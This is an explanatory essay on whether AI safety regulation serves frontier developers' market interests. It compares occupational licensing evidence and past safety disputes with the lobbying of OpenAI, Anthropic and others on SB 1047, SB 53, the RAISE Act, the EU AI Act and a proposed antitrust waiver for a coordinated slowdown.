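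Studies of occupational licensing usually find no clear improvement in service quality. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?* (2015), a White House report looked at 12 studies of quality, and only two linked stricter licensing to better services. Nine of 11 studies of prices found significant increases.

The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* has a longer list, with 29 entries. Licensing had no effect on quality in 12, mixed effects in nine, a positive effect in five and a negative effect in three. The institute sues governments to end licensing rules, so it has an interest in the result. Only six entries measured health or deaths. One of these found an improvement, two had mixed results and three found no effect. The rest used measures such as school test scores, complaints, online ratings and, in a study of airline pilots, flight delays.

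*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large website where people hire professionals for home improvements. In states with stricter licensing, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied. Customers also gave more weight to a professional's reviews than to whether the website had verified a licence. This is good evidence about service but weaker evidence about safety, because a customer may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring later starts a fire.

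A study of Uber drivers in Houston, reported in CLEAR's *Research*, found that those who joined after deregulation had the same passenger ratings and drove the same way as those who had previously held licences. This casts doubt on the value of licensing for ordinary trips, but ratings and driving behaviour are unlikely to show whether licensing prevents rare assaults.

The best evidence of a benefit from licensing comes from childbirth a century ago. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 US states began to require licences for midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares the change in maternal deaths in those states with the change elsewhere, allowing for differences such as doctors per person, the share of people living in cities, and milk and water quality. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. That is roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000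 births, based on the average of about 648 in the data.

Licensing probably reduced deaths among midwives' own patients by more than the overall 7%, because midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War. If licensing had no effect on the other 60%, deaths among midwives' patients must have fallen by about 18%.

Greater knowledge of hygiene in general, rather than licensing, might have saved mothers in the states that licensed midwives. Anderson and colleagues tested this by looking at deaths from blood poisoning and tetanus unrelated to childbirth. Licensing laws made no difference to those deaths, so better hygiene in general is an unlikely explanation.

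Doctors competed with midwives and had campaigned against them for years. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, the infection that caused about half of maternal deaths, and many wanted to abolish midwifery. But studies at the time found that mothers died more often under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's. Doctors could carry infections from other patients, and they often used forceps unnecessarily. The comparison may be unfair to doctors, since midwives were supposed to call them to difficult births. The doctors were right that many midwives needed training, but the ban many of them wanted could have left mothers worse off.

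### Why the two kinds of research disagree

Safety warnings may seem usually true to someone who reads only about health scares and mostly excuses to someone who reads only about licensing, partly because the warnings came from different people. Scientists and public agencies raised many of the alarms on Hansen and Tickner's list, and slow procedures and court challenges stop many weak warnings from becoming regulations. Licensing, by contrast, often begins with a request from the people who will profit from it.

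Hansen and Tickner also asked whether a danger existed, while licensing researchers ask whether a rule made things better. A rule can fail to help even when the danger is real. Bad electrical work can kill people, but this does not prove that an extra year of training prevents it.

Research on safety warnings and research on licensing also treat unclear evidence differently. Hansen and Tickner call a warning false only when there is good evidence of safety, so doubtful cases make false alarms look rare. Licensing researchers record a study that cannot detect a benefit as "no effect", which makes the rules look useless. Most licensing studies also compare strict rules with slightly looser ones, whereas Anderson and colleagues could compare licensing with no regulation, the comparison likely to show the greatest benefit.

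*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020 and finds evidence of both public and private motives. States licensed an occupation earlier, and more often, if mistakes could seriously hurt customers. But they were also more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration brought in more competitors. In nine major occupations, the chance of regulation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. Over time, licensing also spread to occupations where the risk to customers was less clear.

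### Signs that were visible beforehand

People who have to decide about a new product cannot wait for the official inquiry. The table below compares six possible signs of a true warning with the information available before the outcome, though sometimes only insiders or regulators had that information.

| Dispute | People without a stake agree | Insiders warn at personal cost | Warning names a specific failure | Entrant refuses an affordable test | Rule also binds incumbents | Critics accept certification |
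|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan (refuted) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theranos (refuted) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crop dusters (refuted) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Cruise (refuted) | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | On paper | No |
| Uber and Lyft (mixed) | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| DJI (mixed) | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
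| SmileDirectClub (mixed) | Unclear | No | Yes | Partly | On paper | Partly |
| Waymo (mixed) | Partly | No | Partly | No | On paper | No |
| AT&T (upheld) | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Teeth whitening (upheld) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

It is easy to find signs that fit ten cases whose outcomes are already known, so a fair test would apply the same six signs to new disputes. The first four mainly help show whether the danger is real, and the last two whether the rule is a good one.

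A company's refusal to be tested was one of the most useful signs that a warning about it was sound. OceanGate and Theranos both turned down checks they could afford, while neither of the two cases where the accusation was upheld involved such a refusal. Cruise, which was more dangerous than Waymo, also published less. But this sign doesn't help with crop dusters, because the danger to them comes from thousands of drone operators and the rules about who gives way, which no single company's openness can settle. DJI's willingness to be reviewed was not enough either, since a later software update could change what its drones do.

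OceanGate and Theranos were the only cases in which insiders gave warnings and suffered for it, and they were right both times. Insiders' silence in the other cases proves little, because employees may know things they don't make public. Uber's employees had studied sexual assaults for years before court records revealed their findings. AT&T's staff wrote privately that they could find no evidence of harm. That admission would have greatly helped AT&T's competitors, but outsiders learned of it through a lawsuit.

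Agreement from people without a stake also helped show whether a warning was sound, even in the mixed cases. Insurance researchers contradicted the unions about Waymo's crashes, while schools confirmed that its cars were passing stopped school buses. But people without a stake can be wrong. The FCC sold no telephones, yet it upheld the ban on the Hush-A-Phone, and in 1976 the flu experts who met President Ford voted unanimously for mass vaccination.

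The specificity of a warning was of little use in judging whether the accusation was right, though specific warnings sound more convincing than vague ones. AT&T described exactly how a faulty machine could electrocute a repairman, and dentists could list the ways peroxide might hurt a customer. Details help only when somebody checks them. Karl Stanley told Rush which part of Titan's hull he thought was failing, and a pilot later found a crack in the hull. AT&T's staff looked for cases of harm and found none.

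A rule that also binds incumbents is reassuring if complying is a burden to them. Other submersible operators had paid for the certification they wanted Rush to get, whereas North Carolina's dentists ordered only their competitors to stop. But some rules that apply to everyone require only the entrant to change anything. A taxi driver already complies with a rule that every car must have a human operator, and an orthodontist's office normally meets a rule that a dentist must be in the building.

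Critics who would accept certification instead of a ban usually wanted a better rule, but their willingness to accept it is a weaker guide to whether the danger was real. Drivers' unions insisted on a human operator in every robotaxi, and Cruise's cars were in fact dangerous. Accepting certification doesn't prove good faith either. Some of the doctors who supported licences for midwives did so because they thought abolishing midwifery was impractical. Incumbents may also ask for more later. Carollo and colleagues found that states eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration rules with compulsory licences.

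## What AI companies are accused of and what they have lobbied for

The incumbents in this dispute are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They are unusual among companies accused of using safety warnings to protect their market, because they are warning about their own products. The rules they ask for on advanced AI would bind them too, but critics answer that the rules would hurt smaller competitors more.

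### The licensing proposal of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new federal agency to a US Senate subcommittee. The agency would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could withdraw a licence if a developer broke safety standards. Altman also suggested outside audits and said the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects.

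Licensing gives the state control over who may enter a market, a power Stigler expected industries to seek. A newcomer close to matching OpenAI would have needed an agency's permission to go further, and OpenAI would probably have helped write that agency's standards. Three prominent critics made the accusation within six months, and each had an interest of his own.

In his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that Yandle's "bootleggers" in AI were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that such a cartel could shut out, though it had also reportedly bought some OpenAI shares.

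Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source software. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, which save money when good models are free.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was releasing its Llama models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A licensing agency could have made such releases very difficult, since a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

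LeCun's best argument was that fear of AI could leave a few companies in control of it, which would be a catastrophe. That would be a serious objection to licensing even if every warning about AI were sincere, but it does not show that advanced AI is safe. LeCun also had technical reasons for doubting that AI would escape human control, which have to be judged separately.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, questions the sincerity of some accusations of capture because they seem to serve the accusers' own interests. Its examples include statements by Andreessen and LeCun.

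Altman later dropped the idea of licensing, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had planned to use licensing to keep out rivals, it gave up that plan within two years. The reversal is also a reason not to treat the 2023 testimony as a guide to what OpenAI would support.

### Sacks, Baker and Amodei

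After 2023 the accusation shifted towards Anthropic. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of increasingly powerful AI. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. His concern about state laws has some merit, because a large company can more easily afford lawyers to help it comply with different rules in many states than a company of ten people can.

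Amodei replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, since they were among its most important customers. This answers only part of the charge. Start-ups that build apps on Claude are customers, but those that train their own models are competitors, and those that switch to free open-weight models stop paying Anthropic.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, had financial interests too. In November 2025 the New York Times counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments. He had ethics waivers from the government, and he dismissed the article. Many of those companies would probably gain from lighter regulation, though not all of them.

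*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new round of the dispute in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not denied it. Baker's claim is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, so it is poor evidence either way.

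Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for AI companies. As a technology investor, Baker had a financial stake in this. Amodei had at least as much at stake, because Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei argued that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what the rules require. He wrote that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow frontier developers while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. He added that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. Open-weight models only partly solve this, since people still need computers to run them.

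Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He said models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. He summed up the disagreement by saying Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thought it "too powerful to centralize".

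Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Big chains probably find it easier to comply, but the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is evidence against the claim that all regulation ends in capture. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a new frontier AI company, unlike a new restaurant, needs billions of dollars of computers, so the market may have few competitors even without regulation.

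The queue for approval is a good reason to object to the kind of licensing Altman proposed in 2023. But the state bills that Sacks and others attacked Anthropic over didn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

### OpenAI and the European AI Act

OpenAI had already been asking for lighter rules in Europe when Altman called for regulation in Washington. The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. During the negotiations, some proposals would have treated general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, as high-risk by default.

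In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Time magazine obtained the paper and published it in June 2023. By then the European Parliament had approved a version of the AI Act that placed lighter duties on models like GPT-3 and did not treat them all as high-risk. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result.

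About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

OpenAI's argument was partly reasonable. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the second use needs strict rules. But regulating only uses puts the burden on businesses that buy access to the model and can't inspect how OpenAI trained it. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues cited this shift of duties from developers to their customers as an example of what industry capture could produce.

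Newer companies also wanted exemptions. Two of the experts independently mentioned Mistral, a French start-up whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior government official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some of the requirements. In this case an entrant tried to use its political connections to shape the rules, which people usually accuse incumbents of doing.

The final EU AI Act imposes some duties on all companies that provide general-purpose models and more on those that provide the most powerful ones. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign a voluntary code that sets out how to meet these duties, but Meta refused.

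### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, although the bill was much milder than the licensing Altman had proposed. The company argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Google and Andreessen Horowitz also objected. Meta said that the bill would discourage open-weight releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, supported it.

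Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature changed it. Legislators adopted many of its suggestions in August:

- **Enforcement before harm.** The attorney general lost the power to seek penalties for careless safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat.
- **A new regulator.** The bill no longer created a separate state agency for frontier models.
- **Criminal penalties.** Developers who made false statements about safety would face civil penalties instead of prosecution for perjury.

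Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

These changes are hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out rivals. A frontier developer trying to do that would want a strong agency with power to act early, since a well-staffed company can deal with inspectors more easily than a newcomer can. Anthropic asked for a weaker agency with less power to act early. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should punish bad outcomes instead of prescribing methods. That may be right, but the changes also spared Anthropic a regulator that could have penalised it before anything went wrong.

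### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government. The final law went a small way towards this by letting state officials accept equivalent federal incident reports. Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could squeeze out start-ups. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it, although TechCrunch reported that both Meta and OpenAI had lobbied against it.

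Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030. An outside audit is close to the certification that OceanGate refused, and the public would have learned much more from it than from a plan that a company writes for itself. TechCrunch noted that technology companies had opposed such audits in earlier debates, arguing that they were too burdensome.

Anthropic said publicly that SB 53 would legally require practices that it and other frontier developers already followed. It argued that without the law, competition could tempt companies to disclose less. This is a good public reason for the law, but it also fits a strategy of raising rivals' costs. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their own practices in law so that competitors have to operate "at that level".

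New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic had not taken an official position, but Clark, speaking for the company, worried that large fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that it did not apply to small companies.

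Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed the act and called for federal legislation.

### The attempt to override state laws

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary co-operation with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

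Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and proposed a national transparency standard instead. Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks supported pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

One national rule could therefore help small companies more than large ones. But the 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with a national one. Whether pre-emption protects start-ups or just frees everyone from regulation depends on what replaces the state laws.

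The table compares the two frontier developers with their most persistent critic:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Asked for weaker enforcement, then cautiously favoured | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance | Endorsed | Criticised |
| RAISE Act | Welcomed after changes | Worried about fines, welcomed after changes | Opposed |
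| Ten-year ban on state laws | Had asked for relief from state rules | Opposed | Supported pre-emption |

OpenAI's conduct does not fit the accusation well. The company called for strict regulation in 2023 but usually asked for lighter rules when legislators proposed specific ones. Anthropic's conduct fits better, since it has backed laws that bind its competitors. But those laws were fairly weak, and Anthropic had asked for one of them to be weaker.

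### Rival political committees

The companies and their executives also took opposite sides in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not co-ordinate its spending with candidates. It started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It supports a single national framework for AI and opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

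Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by then, about six times Anthropic's gift.

These early totals suggest that people with money in AI were spending it mostly to prevent state regulation. But Anthropic could still gain from rules that the rest of the industry dislikes. Public First also supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips, which would make it harder for Anthropic's Chinese competitors to train models. The restrictions may also protect national security, as Anthropic says they do.

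### What the policy experts feared

Before most of these disputes began, Wei and colleagues asked how companies might capture American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to two people with experience as congressional staff, five academics or researchers, and people at ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

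The study's definition of capture includes weakening a good rule as well as obtaining a bad one to block competitors. Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all. They mentioned industry self-regulation, exemptions for particular companies, and European lobbying to limit which models counted as advanced.

Only three of the 17 interviews discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert said developers were not yet trying to build barriers to competition because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. Another thought the worry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs billions of dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps most newcomers out.

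The first of these reasons is out of date, given Anthropic's revenue. The second still partly applies to companies trying to build the best models, but not to those that adapt or run cheaper ones.

The experts named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as by framing regulation as a loss to China | 15 |
| Direct lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
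| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |

The counts are a rough guide, because the interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited partly through referrals and their own contacts. Experts outside the companies may know little about what executives want, and those at advocacy groups may tend to expect weak rules. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy.

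Still, their main worry has held up fairly well. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all became weaker in the legislature or the governor's office, and companies had asked for some of the changes. The weaker version of a bill isn't always worse, since a badly drafted penalty can do harm. But the people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture rarely mention this lobbying, and some of them did it themselves.

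### The request for an antitrust waiver

Companies can also agree among themselves to compete less, without any new regulation. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for industry-wide limits on how fast AI improves. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed within hours.

Amodei reasoned that a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed a statement in July that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The pressure is probably real, but members of a price-fixing cartel could also say that competition keeps them from raising prices alone.

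An agreement to slow down together might break US antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

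AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption revived the accusation that they are protecting their market. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later called the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In the opinion article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as a ruse.

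The broader the request, the more suspicious it looks. A waiver for sharing information about dangerous failures would do little to protect anyone's market. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a co-ordinated slowdown, which would let the market leaders decide together how hard to compete. But companies outside the agreement could use the slowdown to catch up, so it would protect the leaders best if those rivals had to slow down too.

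### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want to represent other subscribers across the country and seek an injunction and triple damages.

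Their theory of harm, as Levine explains it, is that a subscriber pays partly for a steady supply of better models. If the companies agree to improve them more slowly, the subscriber gets less for the same price. Suppose a $20 subscription would have bought a much better model next year under competition, but buys only a slightly better one because the companies agreed not to compete. The overcharge is the value of the missing improvement.

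That value would be very hard to measure because nobody can observe the models the companies would otherwise have released. The subscribers also concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the executives' public statements and press reports. It cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The request is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a careful company would ask for permission even if it thought its plan was probably lawful. The statement that work had already begun helps the subscribers more, but companies can work on safety without agreeing to slow down.

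The subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, and US law gives them little choice. In a 1961 case about railroads' publicity campaign for laws against their competitors, the truckers, the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law does not forbid companies to lobby together, even if they hope to hurt a competitor. AI companies may therefore jointly ask Congress to slow everyone down, but they take a legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down.

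The complaint also does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. So even if the subscribers won completely, that would not show that the warnings about AI were false.

A real danger might not protect the companies in court either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's rule against members competing on price. The engineers said that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a possible obstacle to weighing safety against lost competition.

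The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked the experts in November whether agreements to slow AI for safety needed special protection. Most of those it quoted opposed a formal exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. But many wanted guidance from regulators. For example, companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Such a review would suit Amodei's narrow request better than a broad exemption, because officials could approve talks about safety tests and refuse an agreement on release dates. Another expert preferred regulation in advance, with the government setting the limits.

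By early October the subscribers had served the complaint on all four companies, and the court had not yet decided whether the subscribers could represent others. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the judge has set the first case conference for 23 December 2026.

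## Whether AI safety rules would shut out smaller developers

Whether a safety rule favours large companies depends partly on its fixed costs, such as the cost of writing a plan or hiring a lawyer. A large company can spread these costs over more customers.

### What earlier rules cost small firms

In May 2018 the European Union began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data. It covers almost any company that handles Europeans' data, however small. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising. Within a week of enforcement, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose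 by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained market share.

The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but Johnson and colleagues found that it lasted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely.

The GDPR's effect on apps looks more serious. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, and found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Users would probably have wanted some of the missing apps, because the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, NBER's summary of the study. The remaining apps were less intrusive, so users did get some of the privacy the law promised.

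Mid-sized firms can spend proportionally more on complying with regulations than small ones. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, uses data on workers' occupations from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of firms' wage spending that went to complying with regulations. The average was 1.34%, and the share peaked in workplaces with about 500 employees. A likely reason is that many American rules exempt small firms and the largest firms can spread the fixed costs, while mid-sized firms have neither advantage.

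A toy safety law shows how testing costs can weigh more heavily on small producers. In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy maker, recalled about two million toys because their paint contained too much lead. Congress responded in 2008 with stricter lead limits and mandatory third-party testing of children's products. The Handmade Toy Alliance, which represented small makers, said laboratories were charging up to $4,000 per toy design. A $4,000 test adds $20 to the cost of each toy for someone who makes 200 wooden cars, but less than half a cent for a company that makes a million.

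Mattel also won permission in 2009 to test its toys in its own laboratories, which the law allowed if they were protected from company pressure. The incumbent that had caused the scare found the new rule easier to meet than its small competitors did. In 2011 Congress let companies with revenue of $1 million or less skip some outside tests for products they made in small numbers. They still had to meet the lead limits, so the exemption made it cheaper to prove that a toy was safe without allowing dangerous toys.

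### Who falls above the AI thresholds

Recent AI laws have built in exemptions from the start. They measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and most also take account of money:

| Law | Models covered | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Any developer of such a model |
| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ operations | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
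| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Those that had spent over $100 million training such models |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Any size |

The revenue test limits the full duties in California and New York to companies on the scale of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A smaller company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must still publish a report about it and tell the state about serious incidents, but does not have to publish a safety plan. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53.

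Europe's threshold is ten times lower and covers more companies. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, the French start-up that lobbied for an exemption, used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train its Large 2 model.

Running 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to the total, which is already more than a typical start-up can pay.

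### A worked example

Suppose complying with a disclosure law costs $10 million a year, whatever the company's size. This would be about 7% of the cost of that training run. It is probably too high for SB 53, since the biggest developers already did most of what the law requires. The table applies this cost to three imaginary companies, first without a threshold and then with one that exempts only the start-up:

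| | Frontier developer | Mid-sized developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual spending on AI models | $2 billion | $400 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the rule without a threshold | 0.5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Cost of the rule with a threshold | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

Without a threshold, the rule could drive the start-up out of business. A threshold gives the start-up a small advantage over both competitors, as Dario Amodei said Anthropic intended. The mid-sized company is then the worst off, much like the mid-sized firms in Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic's data. Legislators could help that company by phasing in duties as companies grow, but a cost of 2.5% is unlikely to stop a company that is growing quickly.

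### How thresholds go out of date

A threshold based only on computing operations can become too strict for small companies. If the price of computing halves twice, the $140 million training run will cost $35 million, and many more start-ups will be able to afford it. A second test based on spending or revenue would keep most of them exempt.

The threshold can also become too lax, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even the European threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3 in 2024, yet the model competed with much more expensive American ones.

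Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but that would cover the small companies the threshold was meant to exempt. Testing what a model can do would avoid this problem, though someone would have to pay for the tests. California has told a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can change its threshold without a new law.

Revenue tests have a different weakness, because a company could raise enough money to train a very powerful model while having almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product.

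### Waiting for approval

A rule that costs little to comply with can still hurt a start-up if it causes delay. If the start-up in the example had to wait six months for permission to release its only model, it would spend $25 million during the wait while earning nothing from the model. A frontier developer could keep selling its older models. SB 53 only requires disclosure, so it is much less of a barrier than the licensing Sam Altman proposed in 2023.

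Disclosure also offers less protection, because it can reveal to the public that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release. Anthropic has since asked for a stronger measure. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) cites a Politico report from October that the company was quietly promoting a federal bill. The bill would let the government block a release if there was an imminent risk of the model killing more than 50 people.

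Such a power would restrict competition less if officials had to show that a model is this dangerous, because most start-ups could then release theirs without asking permission. If every developer first had to prove that its model is safe, the result would be close to licensing.

### Why AI rules may be easy to capture

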